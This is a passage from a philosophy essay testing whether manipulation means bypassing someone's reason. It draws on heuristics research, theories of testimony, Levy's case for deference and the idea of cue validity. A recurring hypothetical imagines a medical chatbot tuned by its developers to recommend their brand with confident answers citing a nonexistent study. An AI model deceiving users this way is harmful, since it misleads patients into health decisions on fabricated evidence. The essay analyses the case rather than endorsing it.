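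But the result depends on how one describes the environment. Douglas raises this problem for a prison cafeteria whose staff put the healthiest food at eye level, where prisoners are more likely to choose it. Whether choosing whatever stands out serves people's ends may depend on whether one considers choices in general, choices of food, or choices of food in a prison. Similarly, if the patients' environment is "confident medical answers that cite a study", both patients decided equally rationally, and the sales-tuned chatbot engaged its user's reason as much as the honest one did. If the environment is "answers from this particular chatbot", the second patient decided irrationally, which seems harsh when they had no way of knowing what its developers had done.

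Most people would want to say that the second patient was reasonable and that the developers manipulated the patient anyway. Schmidt's definition alone doesn't support that conclusion, because it assesses how the patient decided, and the complaint is about the developers. David Thorstad, a philosopher who defends bounded rationality, notes a related criticism from other philosophers, that theories of bounded rationality make rationality depend too much on context. The bypassing test needs some dependence on context, but someone still has to say which features of the context count.

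### The dispute over biases

A defender of the test may reject the idea that success makes a way of deciding rational. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, whose research on heuristics and biases began around 1970, measured people's judgments against logic and probability theory. In their most famous problem, people read a description of Linda that makes her sound like a feminist and not at all like a bank teller. Most say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This violates probability theory, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

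Tversky and Kahneman disagreed with Gigerenzer less about whether shortcuts usually work than about what to conclude when shortcuts conflict with logic. Hortal points out that Tversky and Kahneman called ease of recall an "ecologically valid clue" to how common something is, because people generally find frequent events easier to remember. But he also shows that they consistently used the language of error, with terms such as "violation" and "illusion". The errors that many shortcuts produce make it natural to see them as failures of reason. On that view, an influencer who uses shortcuts is taking advantage of a mistake, which is roughly what the bypassing test says a manipulator does.

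*The rationality wars* (Gigerenzer, 2024), a history of the dispute by one of its main participants, argues that many of the supposed errors come from judging people by the wrong standard. In the Linda problem, "probable" can mean "plausible", as it does in ordinary speech, and it is more plausible that Linda is a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Gigerenzer says the error largely disappears when researchers instead ask how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers.

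The evidence is more mixed than Gigerenzer's account suggests. In 2001, Barbara Mellers refereed a joint experiment by Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig, one of Gigerenzer's collaborators. Asking about frequencies did not remove the error on its own, but under some wordings the error disappeared once the experimenters also removed the unrelated items from the list. So people can apply the rule, but only if the question makes it fairly easy to see.

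Gigerenzer also argues more generally that the standard theory of rational choice fits what the statistician Leonard Savage called small worlds, such as a lottery, where one can list every possible outcome. Most important decisions aren't like that, so there may be no best answer to judge a shortcut against. He adds that he and two colleagues searched more than a thousand articles on supposed biases for evidence that these made people poorer, less healthy or shorter-lived, and found none. This is striking, although most of those studies were presumably not designed to look for such harms.

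Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that Gigerenzer was guilty of "normative agnosticism", meaning that he refused to say what correct reasoning is. That seems unfair, since he judges reasoning by how often it gets the right answer. They could fairly point out, though, that he needs probability theory to do this, as in the formula for the three sisters. Gigerenzer can accept this and still deny that the sisters themselves have to reason by the formula to be rational.

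Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths take a position between the two sides, which they call resource rationality. They consider a heuristic rational if it makes the best use of a mind's limited computation, given the time and effort that thinking requires. Some biases make sense by this standard. For example, a person who estimates a price by adjusting up from a suggested figure may stop too soon, but stopping can be reasonable because each further adjustment takes effort and improves the estimate less than the one before.

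Todd and Gigerenzer had already criticized theories of this type. They argued that calculating when further thought stops being worthwhile might take even more knowledge and computing power than solving the original problem. Lieder and Griffiths can answer that the person doesn't have to do this calculation. Evolution and experience may have shaped the heuristic, and the researcher does the calculation to evaluate it. The two approaches still explain the value of shortcuts differently, since less-is-more effects can occur even when thinking takes no time or effort. But both allow an automatic shortcut to be rational, which is all that the objection to the bypassing test requires.

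Hortal thinks that neither side should expect its standard to cover every case, since psychologists, economists and philosophers use the concept of rationality for different purposes. He cites a late remark by Kahneman that full coherence is too demanding a standard because people can't achieve it. This pluralism may well be right about the academic dispute, but it doesn't help when the standards give different answers about whether someone's reason has been bypassed.

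Suppose a patient agrees to an operation when the surgeon mentions a 90% survival rate, but would have refused if told of a 10% death rate. By the standard of consistency this is an error, and the surgeon's wording exploited it. Gigerenzer, however, cites research suggesting that speakers convey an unspoken message through their choice of frame, and that listeners are good at picking it up. A surgeon who talks about survival may be hinting that the operation is a good idea. If surgeons generally choose their words that way, a patient who is swayed by them is responding to real evidence, namely the surgeon's opinion. Whether that is rational depends on when people are entitled to rely on someone else's opinion.

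## The case that trusting what others say is rational

People rely on other people's word for nearly everything they know. Few have seen a virus, and most know their date of birth only because somebody told them. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume wrote that no kind of reasoning is "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from what others report. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, quotes the remark and notes that most philosophers agree that people gain knowledge this way, and argue mainly about how and when they do.

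Experts depend on others just as much. Levy (2022), in *Bad Beliefs*, points out that the paper reporting the detection of the Higgs boson had more than 5,000 authors, none of whom could have checked all of it. He also describes how a British team reported a hole in the ozone layer over the Antarctic in 1985, although data from a NASA satellite seemed to show nothing unusual. A physicist then discovered that the satellite had measured the low ozone levels, but its software had removed them as outliers. Many scientists who relied on the data didn't know the software corrected it.

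Since nobody can weigh the evidence for everything they believe, philosophers ask what a hearer needs instead. They have two main theories.

### Whether trust needs reasons

Reductionists think that a hearer needs reasons to trust the speaker. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out, a hearer is justified in believing what a speaker says if and only if:

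1. the hearer has positive reasons to think that the testimony is reliable, and these reasons do not ultimately rest on testimony themselves; and
2. the hearer has no undefeated defeater. A defeater is information that removes or weakens the support a belief had, such as the news that a company pays the doctor to recommend its drug. It is undefeated if nothing else the hearer knows cancels it out.

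Reductionism holds that trust in testimony reduces to perception, memory and inference. The hearer hears the words, remembers that similar reports have usually been right, and infers that this one probably is too. The view goes back to Hume, and Elizabeth Fricker has defended a version of it more recently. Its main attraction is that it rules out gullibility. If hearers didn't need positive reasons to trust a speaker, they could justifiably believe a random blogger just because they knew nothing against the blogger.

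Global reductionists say that hearers need reasons to think testimony reliable in general. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady objects that nobody could gather such reasons. A person would have to check a great many claims about history, medicine and biology without relying on anyone else's word. Asking Bill whether Alice told the truth doesn't help, because Bill's word would need checking too. Fricker adds that the reliability of testimony varies too much for a general verdict to mean much. A person's friends may be very reliable about what music they like and much less reliable about politics.

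Fricker's own view is local reductionism, on which hearers need reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion. This requirement is much easier to meet. If a friend says he has a new puppy, the hearer can go and look, and a few such checks reveal something about the friend's honesty. But a three-year-old has had little chance to check what a parent says, and a traveler who asks a stranger for directions knows almost nothing about the stranger. Both seem justified in believing what they are told. Fricker makes an exception for young children. Tim Kenyon suggests that context can give the traveler reasons for trust even when the traveler knows little about the speaker. For example, people on the street rarely gain anything by sending a tourist the wrong way.

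Non-reductionists hold that hearers may believe what someone tells them unless they have a reason not to. Thomas Reid, a contemporary and critic of Hume, thought that God had given people a disposition to tell the truth and a matching disposition to believe one another. He also compared testimony with perception, and thought people could trust speakers, as they trust their eyes, without first proving them reliable. Coady argues that words could hardly have kept shared meanings if people had not mostly used them to say true things.

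According to Tyler Burge's Acceptance Principle, a person is entitled to accept as true whatever someone presents as true and the person can understand, "unless there are stronger reasons not to do so" (quoted in Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010, *Epistemic Vigilance*). Burge argues that language preserves a belief from one person to another, much as memory preserves it from one day to the next.

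Critics say this justifies gullibility. In an example from Jennifer Lackey, someone sees aliens drop a notebook containing what seems to be a report, in English, that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no evidence that it is false, but also no idea whether aliens tend to be honest, and it seems irrational to believe the report. Some non-reductionists reply that hearers must also watch for signs of trouble. This requirement helps more with the blogger than with the aliens, because the finder wouldn't know which signs suggest that an alien is lying.

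Other philosophers combine the two theories. On one such view, the hearer needs only enough reason that trusting the speaker is not irrational, but the speaker must actually be reliable.

None of these theories requires hearers to weigh the evidence for the claim itself. Under Fricker's theory, the pharmacist's customer needs some grounds for trusting the pharmacist, and years of buying medicines that worked might be enough. Under Burge's, the customer needs no such grounds as long as nothing counts against the pharmacist. Neither side therefore supports a defender of the bypassing test whose only complaint is that the customer never looked at the trial data.

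The theories do differ over the two patients, assuming for now that a chatbot can count as a speaker. Both patients had the same reasons for trust and neither had a defeater, so reductionists and non-reductionists alike must treat them the same way. On the hybrid view, only the first patient's belief is justified, because only the first chatbot was reliable. The second patient's belief is unjustified on this view, even though that patient did nothing wrong.

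### How people filter what they hear

Both theories expect hearers to notice when something counts against a speaker. Sperber and colleagues argue that people have a set of mental mechanisms for this, which they call epistemic vigilance. They reason that the hearer wants true information, but the speaker wants to produce an effect, which a false statement may do just as well. If hearers believed everything, they would often lose more than they gained by listening. Since people have gone on listening to each other, they presumably filter what they hear well enough to make it worthwhile.

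Hearers filter a message partly by its content, checking whether it fits what they already believe, and partly by its source. A good informant has to be competent, meaning they have genuine information, and benevolent, meaning they want to share it with this audience. For example, a hearer may trust Joan about Japanese prints in general but not when she is selling one.

Children evaluate what others tell them from an early age. At 16 months they notice when someone uses a familiar word for the wrong thing. Three-year-olds prefer informants who have been accurate before, and four-year-olds can predict that a dishonest informant will say something false.

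The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues seemed to have evidence that people are much less careful than this. They showed participants statements that supposedly defined Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", and after each one signaled whether it was true or false. When participants were distracted during the signal, they tended to remember false statements as true. Gilbert concluded that people accept a statement automatically and reject it only afterward, if they have attention to spare.

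Sperber and colleagues reply that nobody in the experiment had any reason to care what a Monishna is. Uri Hasson and two colleagues ran similar experiments with statements that would matter if they were false, such as "Patrick is a good father", and found no automatic acceptance. So people may not bother to check a claim when nothing depends on it, but that is different from believing everything at first.

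Vigilance doesn't have to involve conscious thought. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians trust each other not to collide, but they also track where everyone is going, usually without noticing, and pay more attention when someone behaves oddly. This gives some psychological support to the idea that people can be in control without deliberating.

These checks take little effort, though, and some work poorly. In one experiment, participants who saw a face for a tenth of a second judged its trustworthiness much as others did with no time limit (correlation 0.73). This suggests that people judge trustworthiness very quickly, but not that they judge it accurately. People are also bad at detecting lies from a speaker's behavior, including lies told by three-year-olds.

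Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, argues that speakers' honesty is largely a result of hearers' vigilance. If so, trust should be safest where a liar is likely to get caught. The friend with the imaginary puppy would soon be caught, but the developers of the sales-tuned chatbot have less to fear because the patient may never find out that another brand was better.

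### Levy's argument from higher-order evidence

Levy makes a bolder claim than either theory of testimony. He thinks that even people who reject climate science or vaccines have usually formed their beliefs by "genuinely and wholly rational processes". He calls their beliefs bad because they conflict with the relevant experts' view, even though the evidence, or at least that view, is widely available.

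The argument depends on higher-order evidence. The results of a drug trial are first-order evidence, because they bear directly on whether the drug is safe. Higher-order evidence is about how good one's evidence or source is, and for Levy it is mainly other people's opinions. In one of his examples, researchers asked lung specialists whether they would order a CT scan for a patient, and 54% said they would. Other specialists learned that someone had already ordered the scan but it hadn't taken place yet. Only 29% of them canceled it, although 46% of the first group would not have ordered one. The researchers considered this a bias, because the clinical facts were the same. Levy replies that another doctor's decision is evidence too, especially in a case that divides specialists almost evenly.

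Levy thinks deference is directly rational, which is a stricter standard than ecological rationality. Ecological rationality requires only reliable success, so if a benevolent God made dice a reliable guide to investments, it would be ecologically rational to invest by throwing dice. Levy thinks deference also meets the stricter standard because the cues people respond to are evidence for the answer, and strong enough to justify the response. Even the recognition heuristic may qualify, since having heard of a city may be evidence that it is large.

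This makes Levy's argument a bigger problem for the bypassing test than the argument from ecological rationality is. A defender of the test can deny that a shortcut counts as reasoning just because it succeeds, but can hardly deny that responding to evidence counts as reasoning. Levy applies the same idea to nudges, which he treats as unspoken recommendations.

Levy also thinks that laypeople who try to judge the first-order evidence themselves often do worse. His example is Fleming, a climate skeptic who has published in reputable scientific journals and argues that carbon dioxide has no effect on global warming. Levy admits that he doesn't understand Fleming's claims about radiation and expects he would need hundreds of hours of study to rebut them. Someone who felt they had to answer Fleming before continuing to believe in climate change might well lose a true belief. Levy recommends "relatively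 unquestioning deference" to sources with the right credentials.

But people can fake credentials. Opponents of climate science set up a "Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change", whose reports had the same format and sections as those of the real Intergovernmental Panel. Drug companies worked with the publisher Elsevier to produce promotional material that looked like peer-reviewed journals. Levy calls this epistemic pollution. It misleads people who trust the fakes and, once discovered, makes them less willing to trust real journals.

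Levy compares a person who forms a false belief by trusting others to a tourist who gets lost because pranksters tampered with the tourist office's map. The tourist read the map correctly and had no reason to suspect it. Similarly, someone who denies climate change may see that the people around them and the public figures they respect deny it too. Levy thinks this gives them real evidence, and that most people who accept climate science formed their view in much the same way, but by trusting better sources.

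### Sensible and parochial trust

In *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism*, Simpson and Handfield (2025), like Levy, would rather clean up people's sources of information than train people to think critically. But they believe he makes it far too easy to count as rational. His account apparently implies that someone who thinks climate change is a hoax because a favorite podcaster said so is rational.

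This objection draws on the philosopher Alex Worsnip's review of Levy's book. People who believe that the earth is a few thousand years old know that many others disagree, including members of what is in some sense their own community. So Levy has to explain why it is rational for them to give so much weight to their own side. He says that people who share our values are less likely to exploit us. That may be so, but in the terms of Sperber and colleagues, it is a reason to think those people benevolent, not competent, since a kind and honest pastor can still be wrong about geology.

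Levy illustrates the danger of not deferring with nineteenth-century colonial explorers who dismissed what Indigenous people knew about food and could have saved their lives by listening. Simpson and Handfield point out that the explorers deferred to others constantly, for instance about navigation, but wouldn't defer to outsiders. An account of rational deference needs to distinguish this parochial trust from sensible trust, and Simpson and Handfield argue that Levy can't do so without the norms of critical thinking that he rejects.

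Simpson and Handfield also imagine a follower of a doomsday cult. The predicted date passes, and the leader says the world will end twelve months later instead. The follower asks another apparently credible person, who says the group is a cult. Telling the follower to defer to authority doesn't help, because the two authorities disagree. The follower can't evaluate the leader's astronomy, and the leader is still clever and respected, but the follower can notice that the story keeps changing to suit the leader. Simpson and Handfield think people make judgments like this fairly often and get them right with some regularity.

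Their other objection is that Levy's plan for reducing pollution requires somebody to decide which journals and experts deserve to be the public's default sources, by looking at their track records, methods and conflicts of interest. These evaluators can't simply defer to whoever already seems authoritative. But if being an accepted authority is enough to make deference rational, it is hard to see why evaluators should follow different rules from the public.

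Levy could reply that he wrote "relatively" unquestioning, and that in a summary of the book he describes people as deferring flexibly. He says they ignore the majority on a technical question when the experts disagree with it, and give less weight to a speaker with a motive to deceive. This sounds right, but it brings back much of the critical thinking that his opponents wanted.

His definition of direct rationality also seems to require it, because evidence has to be strong enough to justify the response. A podcaster's opinion can be some evidence about the climate, but it doesn't come close to outweighing the opinions of thousands of scientists. The tourist's trust in the map is easier to defend, because the tourist had no conflicting map.

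### When people aren't responding to evidence

In a reply also titled *Bad Beliefs*, Gadsby doubts that people who change their beliefs automatically are always deferring to someone. In the illusory truth effect, people rate a statement as more truthful if they have seen it before. The effect occurs even with implausible statements, claims that fact-checkers have labeled as contested, and claims that conflict with the reader's politics. If readers were deferring to a source they trusted, those warning signs should have prevented the effect.

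Gadsby's other main example is an experiment in which participants prepared to either defend or prosecute a man named Harris, who was charged with embezzlement. Those assigned to defend him came to think him more innocent and of better character. "Defending" him only meant playing a game where they pressed the space bar whenever the word GUILTY appeared. They learned nothing about Harris from the assignment and had no need to think up arguments for him.

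Gadsby calls such processes arational, meaning that they don't respond to evidence at all, either well or badly. To show that a process is rational in Levy's sense, one has to show that people treat the cue as evidence. Gadsby suggests a test for default options, such as the pension contribution already filled in on an employment contract. Employees are told that someone picked the default at random. If they still tend to stick with it, they weren't taking it as a recommendation.

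Gadsby also cites Gilbert's experiments, which are weaker support given what Hasson found. But the other two effects are enough to show that Levy overgeneralizes. Only some automatic changes of belief are responses to evidence, and it takes experiments to find out which.

Defenders of the bypassing test can therefore say that an advertiser who repeats a slogan until it feels true has bypassed people's reason, while a doctor whose patients believe her because of her record has not. This distinction is more plausible than one between fast and slow thinking, but it isn't enough to identify manipulation, since a pharmacist who repeats the correct dose three times to help a customer remember it probably also makes it feel truer.

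The objection to the test doesn't require Levy's view to hold for the podcaster's audience. It requires only that people can accept a claim on someone's word, without weighing the evidence for it, and still be responding well to the evidence they have about the speaker. Levy and his critics agree on this, though they disagree about when to defer. People take a large share of their beliefs from testimony, hearsay and habit, and this alone doesn't mean that anyone has manipulated them. A driver who avoids a bridge because a neighbor heard it was closed is acting on hearsay, whether or not the bridge is closed.

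Levy's tourist example also helps explain the case of the patient who used the sales-tuned chatbot. Schmidt's definition of rationality made it hard to say both that this patient was reasonable and that the developers manipulated them. The map example makes it easy to say both, because the tourist reasoned well and the pranksters still manipulated the tourist. If the patient likewise made sensible use of a confident tone and a citation, then the developers got their result through the patient's reasoning. Anyone who wants to keep the bypassing test has to explain how tampering with the information a person reasons from can count as bypassing their reason.

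## The reply that manipulators use shortcuts where they fail

The pranksters in Levy's example broke the connection between the map and the streets while leaving the tourist's ability to read a map intact. A defender of the bypassing test can say that manipulators usually get around people's reason in this way. A shortcut is reasonable because its cue has some connection to what the person wants to know. Someone who triggers the shortcut where that connection is missing gets the usual response without what normally makes it reasonable.

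Someone exploits a heuristic, then, by triggering it where its cue is no longer a reliable sign of what the person takes it to indicate. According to this reply, influence through a shortcut engages reason when the cue is valid and bypasses it otherwise. A pharmacist's steady manner usually goes with knowledge of medicines, so the customer who responds to it is reasoning well enough. The sales-tuned chatbot cites a study that doesn't exist, so its developers have exploited the patient's trust, even though the patient thinks the same way as the customer.

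The reply also supplies a definition of misfiring, which Levy needs. Levy says that a mental mechanism has misfired when an influence moves people by something that is no reason at all. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, objects that this explains little until someone defines misfiring without circularity. Parmer's example is a tobacco campaign that points out that some attractive people smoke. If misfiring means responding to a cue that is no longer connected with the facts, we can at least investigate whether it has happened.

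The psychologist Egon Brunswik called the strength of this connection a cue's "ecological validity". Goldstein and Gigerenzer say their recognition validity corresponds to it, and they define recognition validity only within a "reference class", such as the 100 largest German cities.

### Why cues stay valid

Some cues are valid because nobody produces them to influence people's judgments. Goldstein and Gigerenzer counted how often the Chicago Tribune mentioned each large German city. The number of articles correlated with the city's population (0.70) and with the share of Chicago residents who had heard of it (0.79). As a result, recognition also correlated with population (0.60). The editors weren't running these stories to influence what readers believed about the size of the cities.

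Competition can also keep a cue valid. People tend to assume that a large prize is unlikely, and Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2022), in *Studies in Ecological Rationality*, describe a simple rule that estimates the chance of winning as the cost of playing divided by the sum of that cost and the possible winnings. A $1 ticket that could win $99 would then have a 1% chance. The rule works because large prizes attract more competitors, which lowers each person's chance of winning. It works badly in a new market where those competitors haven't arrived yet.

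Other cues come from people who do care what effect the cues have, and these need some protection against fakes. One protection is the effort it takes to produce them. In Fortune's *Is the cover letter dead* (2026), the economist Judd Kessler explains that a good cover letter used to show real interest in a job because it took hours to write and nobody could do it for every firm. An applicant who hardly wanted the job could have written one, but had little reason to. Stafford points out in *When trusted signals collapse* that economists and evolutionary biologists both have powerful results about such signals.

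Punishment is another protection. Sperber's argument that vigilant hearers keep speakers honest depends on it, since a liar who gets caught loses the trust of people they will need later. A pharmacist who recommends useless pills may lose customers and perhaps a license.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny argues that sharing the resources people use to think, such as maps and signs, helps keep them reliable, and that exploiting people through these resources would usually cost more than it earned. In *Hostile Scaffolding*, Timms and Spurrett answer that casinos exploit people this way with electronic gambling machines. Casinos very likely cover their costs.

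### How cues lose their validity

When a signal becomes easy to imitate, the effort it once required no longer protects the people who rely on it. Kessler says that generative AI reduced the work of writing a cover letter from a few hours to seconds or minutes, so the letter became what economists call cheap talk. The Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* describes Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert's study of Freelancer.com, where employers may receive about 60 applications within minutes and have little else to judge applicants by. These employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers who tailored their applications to the job before language models arrived, but not afterward.

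*Labor market signals* (2026) likewise concludes that language models make cover letters less informative. The models improved the letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but didn't get the applicants more interviews, because most of the improvement was in standard passages that mattered less to recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using language models put more value on good letters written by people.

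A cue can lose its validity without anyone deceiving or manipulating the people who rely on it. Even if every applicant sends an accurate letter, the letters together can stop showing who is keen.

Shortcuts are less reliable when a sender picks the cue for its effect. Sterelny calls an environment informationally hostile when other creatures with competing interests make its cues unreliable. In one of his examples, which Timms and Spurrett retell, female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* copy the mating flashes of other species and eat the males that respond. Flying toward the right pattern of flashes is a good rule for a male, but it fails when a predator produces the pattern.

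The psychologist Keith Stanovich draws a similar contrast for people. In Quillette's *The Need for Rationality in a Hostile World* (2021), he calls an environment benign if it has useful cues and nobody adjusts their behavior to exploit the people who rely on them. It can turn hostile when others work out which cues people use and "arrange them for their own advantage". His example is the advertising industry, which he says spends $350 billion a year. In Beautiful Minds' *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, he says the vast majority of what fast thinking produces is highly rational, but he thinks people in hostile environments have to override it with slower thinking.

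Nguyen, in *Hostile Epistemology*, doubts that people can do this often enough. There is too much to investigate, so a person who gives up one shortcut usually has to adopt another, which has its own weaknesses. For example, Nguyen chooses liquor by assuming that a better-looking label means a worse drink, since companies run by marketers spend their effort on design. If enough buyers did the same, those companies could switch to plain labels, and Nguyen suspects that some already have.

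Researchers on ecological rationality know about the problem. Kozyreva, Lewandowsky and Hertwig (2020), in *Citizens Versus the Internet*, describe online environments as full of "smart, highly adaptive choice architectures". A website's operator can test several versions of a page in a day, whereas a bottle's label stays the same until someone prints a new one.

Sterelny thinks simple rules will break down against people who try to deceive us. "Catching a ball is one problem; catching a liar is another," he writes. Hertwig and colleagues reply with a computer tournament in which ten strategies played one another in many different two-player games. One of the simpler strategies assumed that the opponent chooses at random and took the action with the best average payoff. It outperformed the Nash equilibrium strategy, which game theorists recommend against an opponent who is also playing it.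 The simple strategy also held up better when players didn't know all the payoffs.

This is good evidence that simple rules can survive competition, but much weaker evidence about how they fare against liars. The players in these games choose their actions simultaneously and send no messages, so none of them can plant a false cue. The successful rule also uses no information about what the opponent wants.

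### What happens when someone buys the cue

The three sisters from Goldstein and Gigerenzer's test can show how much a corrupted cue might reduce accuracy. Suppose the sisters are now asked which of two headache remedies works better, with pairs drawn from a list of 100. If the earlier figures still hold, the middle sister recognizes 50 remedies and can expect to get 67.6% of the pairs right. Recognition is a useful cue for her (*a* = 0.8) because people mostly talk about remedies that have helped them.

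Promoters then start buying publicity for remedies regardless of merit. The middle sister still recognizes 50, but the names she knows are no better on average than the names she doesn't, so *a* falls to 0.5. This affects only the pairs in which she recognizes one remedy, so her expected number of correct answers is now:

2,500 × 0.5 + 612.5 + 735 = 2,597.5

There are 4,950 pairs, so she gets about 52.5% of them right, little better than guessing. Her elder sister, who recognizes all 100 and therefore never uses recognition, still gets 60%. The middle sister follows the same rule as before, just as carefully.

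The promoters can do damage without corrupting every name. The middle sister loses her lead once *a* drops below about 0.65, which on these figures happens when the promoters have bought about half of the names she knows. If the makers of the worst remedies advertise most, *a* can fall below 0.5, and she would then do better to choose the remedy she has never heard of.

Goldstein and Gigerenzer tested whether repetition can create this kind of empty recognition. They showed 16 residents of Munich the names of large American cities over four weekly sessions. When asked which of two cities was larger, the participants chose a city they knew only from the experiment over one whose name they had never seen 74.3% of the time. Their accuracy on questions repeated from the first week fell from 74.8% to 71.3%. The drop and the group were both small, but the participants had a month to look up the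 answers or ask a friend, which may have kept their accuracy from falling further.

Advertisers can do the same thing on a larger scale. Because recognition follows media coverage more closely than it follows the facts, Goldstein and Gigerenzer suggest that a firm may prefer paying for recognition to improving its product. They cite Oliviero Toscani's advertisements for the clothing company Benetton, which showed images such as a corpse in a pool of blood and said nothing about the clothes. Toscani reported that the campaign made Benetton one of the five most recognized names in the world. Even bought recognition may carry a little information, since a company with terrible products is less likely to earn back the cost from repeat customers, so *a* need not fall all the way to 0.5.

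### Four test cases

An honest speaker can give a misleading cue. For years, Nguyen missed out on an excellent local rye because the distiller's sibling, an artist, had made lovely labels for it. The labels triggered Nguyen's rule in a case where the rule gave the wrong answer. If that were enough for manipulation, the distiller would have manipulated Nguyen into not buying the distiller's own whiskey, and a doctor who confidently passed on a textbook's mistake would be manipulating the patient.

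A defender could say that these people's reason was bypassed but that nobody manipulated them. That is sensible, but it gives up the original test, under which bypassing reason makes an influence manipulative. Alternatively, the defender could define exploitation partly by facts about the sender. Timms and Spurrett do this for what they call hostile scaffolding, which must serve one agent's interests by undermining another's. The distiller gains nothing from the lost sale, and neither does the doctor from the mistake.

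A manipulator can trigger a valid cue to produce a true belief. In *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging*, Grundmann (2021) imagines a political party whose charismatic leader has committed murder. The evidence proves it, but loyal members hesitate to believe it. A public relations manager therefore makes the leader look unsympathetic and suspicious, and the members become convinced of his guilt.

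A shady appearance is normally poor evidence of murder, but making people look shady reliably leads to true beliefs if the manager knows the facts, wants the members to believe the truth, and is systematically effective. Grundmann concludes that the members know their leader is guilty and that the manager bypassed their reasoning altogether. The evidence played no part in changing their minds, and the same pictures would have convinced them even if they had never had any evidence.

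So Grundmann thinks a process can be reliable and still bypass reason. A defender of this reply must either disagree or say that only the manager was reliable and that the members' own cue, the leader's looks, remained invalid. The second option seems better, since the members weren't knowingly relying on the manager's judgment. But people who trust a pharmacist's manner may not be knowingly relying on the pharmacy school's standards either, and those standards are much of what makes the manner a valid cue.

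A cue can be valid on average but false in a particular case, and the sender may know this. Suppose a doctor's recommendations are right 95% of the time, but the doctor recommends a drug to a patient knowing that it won't help, because the manufacturer pays for each prescription. If validity means the average over all the doctor's recommendations, the cue has a validity of 0.95 and the doctor has exploited nothing. That can't be correct, because the patient believes the lie on the strength of the doctor's good record.

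The defender needs to look at a narrower set of occasions, those on which the doctor recommends a drug for money while believing it useless. As Pohl's pairs of Swiss mountains showed, whoever selects the cases can make a good rule fail without changing its average accuracy. Requiring the cue to be right on the particular occasion doesn't help, because every honest mistake would then count as exploitation, while a lie that happened to be true would not count.

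In Douglas's prison cafeteria, the staff put the healthiest food at eye level and tell the prisoners why. Most prisoners presumably want to live to see their grandchildren, and taking whatever stands out now serves that end more reliably than it did before. According to this reply, the staff have manipulated nobody because they have made the shortcut work better, and many people would agree.

Douglas then changes the example from food to a spray. The cafeteria is cold and the prisoners drink too little, so the staff release a hormone into the air that makes the prisoners thirsty. The staff again announce what they are doing. Responding to thirst is normally a good way to stay hydrated, and the spray makes it work better in the cold room. If improving a shortcut's results is enough to engage reason, the spray engages the prisoners' reason as much as the shelving does. Most people would probably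 say that the spray clearly bypasses their reason. A defender might say that thirst no longer tracks dehydration, because the prisoners would now feel thirsty whether or not they needed water. But the eye-level shelf tracks health only because the staff keep putting healthy food there.

Parmer discusses a similar difficulty about voters who tend to choose the first candidate on the ballot. If the first candidate were usually the best, for some reason unknown to the voters, their shortcut would produce good choices, but they would deny that a candidate's place on the list was any reason to vote for that candidate. Parmer largely accepts that this isn't a good rule for these voters to reason with. If so, a valid cue isn't always enough for an influence to engage someone's reason, and the person may also have to be able to see the cue as a reason.

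### Which environment counts

The case of the bribed doctor required a narrower set of occasions, but the idea of cue validity doesn't determine how narrow the set should be. Philosophers call this the generality problem. It arises for reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs. Any actual process belongs to many types. Someone reading a stopped clock is using eyesight, reading a dial, and reading that particular clock, and these types of process differ greatly in reliability. Grundmann, a reliabilist, admits he has no convincing solution, though he mentions several that others have proposed.

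The problem also arises outside philosophers' examples. When Goldstein and Gigerenzer surveyed 20 residents of Berlin, recognition had an average validity of 0.95 for the ten largest Indian cities, 0.81 for the 15 largest Italian provinces and 0.64 for the ten largest seas. Recognition has no single validity for "places" in general, because the figure depends on which places one lists and in what proportions.

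Suppose that 90% of confident medical answers with a citation are correct, but only 60% of those from chatbots whose makers are selling something, and none of those from the sales-tuned chatbot when it recommends its brand. The answer that the second patient received belongs to all three groups. Someone who already thinks the developers manipulated the patient will choose the third group, and someone defending the developers will choose the first. If people choose the group to fit a verdict they have already reached, explaining "bypass" in terms of "environment" has not removed the vagueness.

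Hertwig and colleagues, writing for a different purpose, suggest a way to make the choice less arbitrary. They argue that researchers need theories of what produces an environment's structure, because a list of structures isn't enough to predict when a heuristic will stop working. A defender could therefore group together the occasions on which the same process produces the cue. One chatbot cites a study because its developers tested it for accuracy, while the other produces a citation because citations sell pills. The defender can then separate the two without calling either one manipulative. However, processes can also be described broadly or narrowly, and "a language model that has learned what convincing answers look like" may fit both chatbots.

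Another reply is to judge a cue by the environment the person reasonably believes they are in. The second patient reasonably assumed that somebody had checked the chatbot's medical answers and that the studies it cited were real. In that environment, a confident answer with a citation is a valid cue. The patient therefore reasoned well, and the developers exploited the difference between the environment the patient expected and the one they had built, so the patient, like Levy's tourist, can be both reasonable and manipulated.

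But this reply oddly implies that notorious manipulators should be judged more leniently than new ones, because once people learn that an environment is hostile, they can no longer reasonably expect its cues to be valid. If everyone knew that most medical chatbots were sales tools, the second patient's trust would be unreasonable, and the developers would no longer be exploiting a reasonable expectation. One might accept this leniency for a used-car lot, where buyers expect exaggeration and discount it, but knowing that a seller is biased doesn't always stop the shortcut from working. Parmer suggests that a person who suspects that a cafeteria's "Wellness Guru" is really there to raise profits can treat the layout as no reason to choose anything. As far as Parmer knew, nobody had directly tested whether that suspicion would interrupt the shortcut.

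The remaining reply adds the condition that a sender exploits a heuristic only if they trigger it knowing that its cue fails in the case at hand, or not caring whether it does. This condition clears the honest doctor with the faulty textbook but not the bribed doctor. It also makes the generality problem much less serious. The bribed doctor knows that this recommendation is false, so it hardly matters how often the doctor's other recommendations are true.

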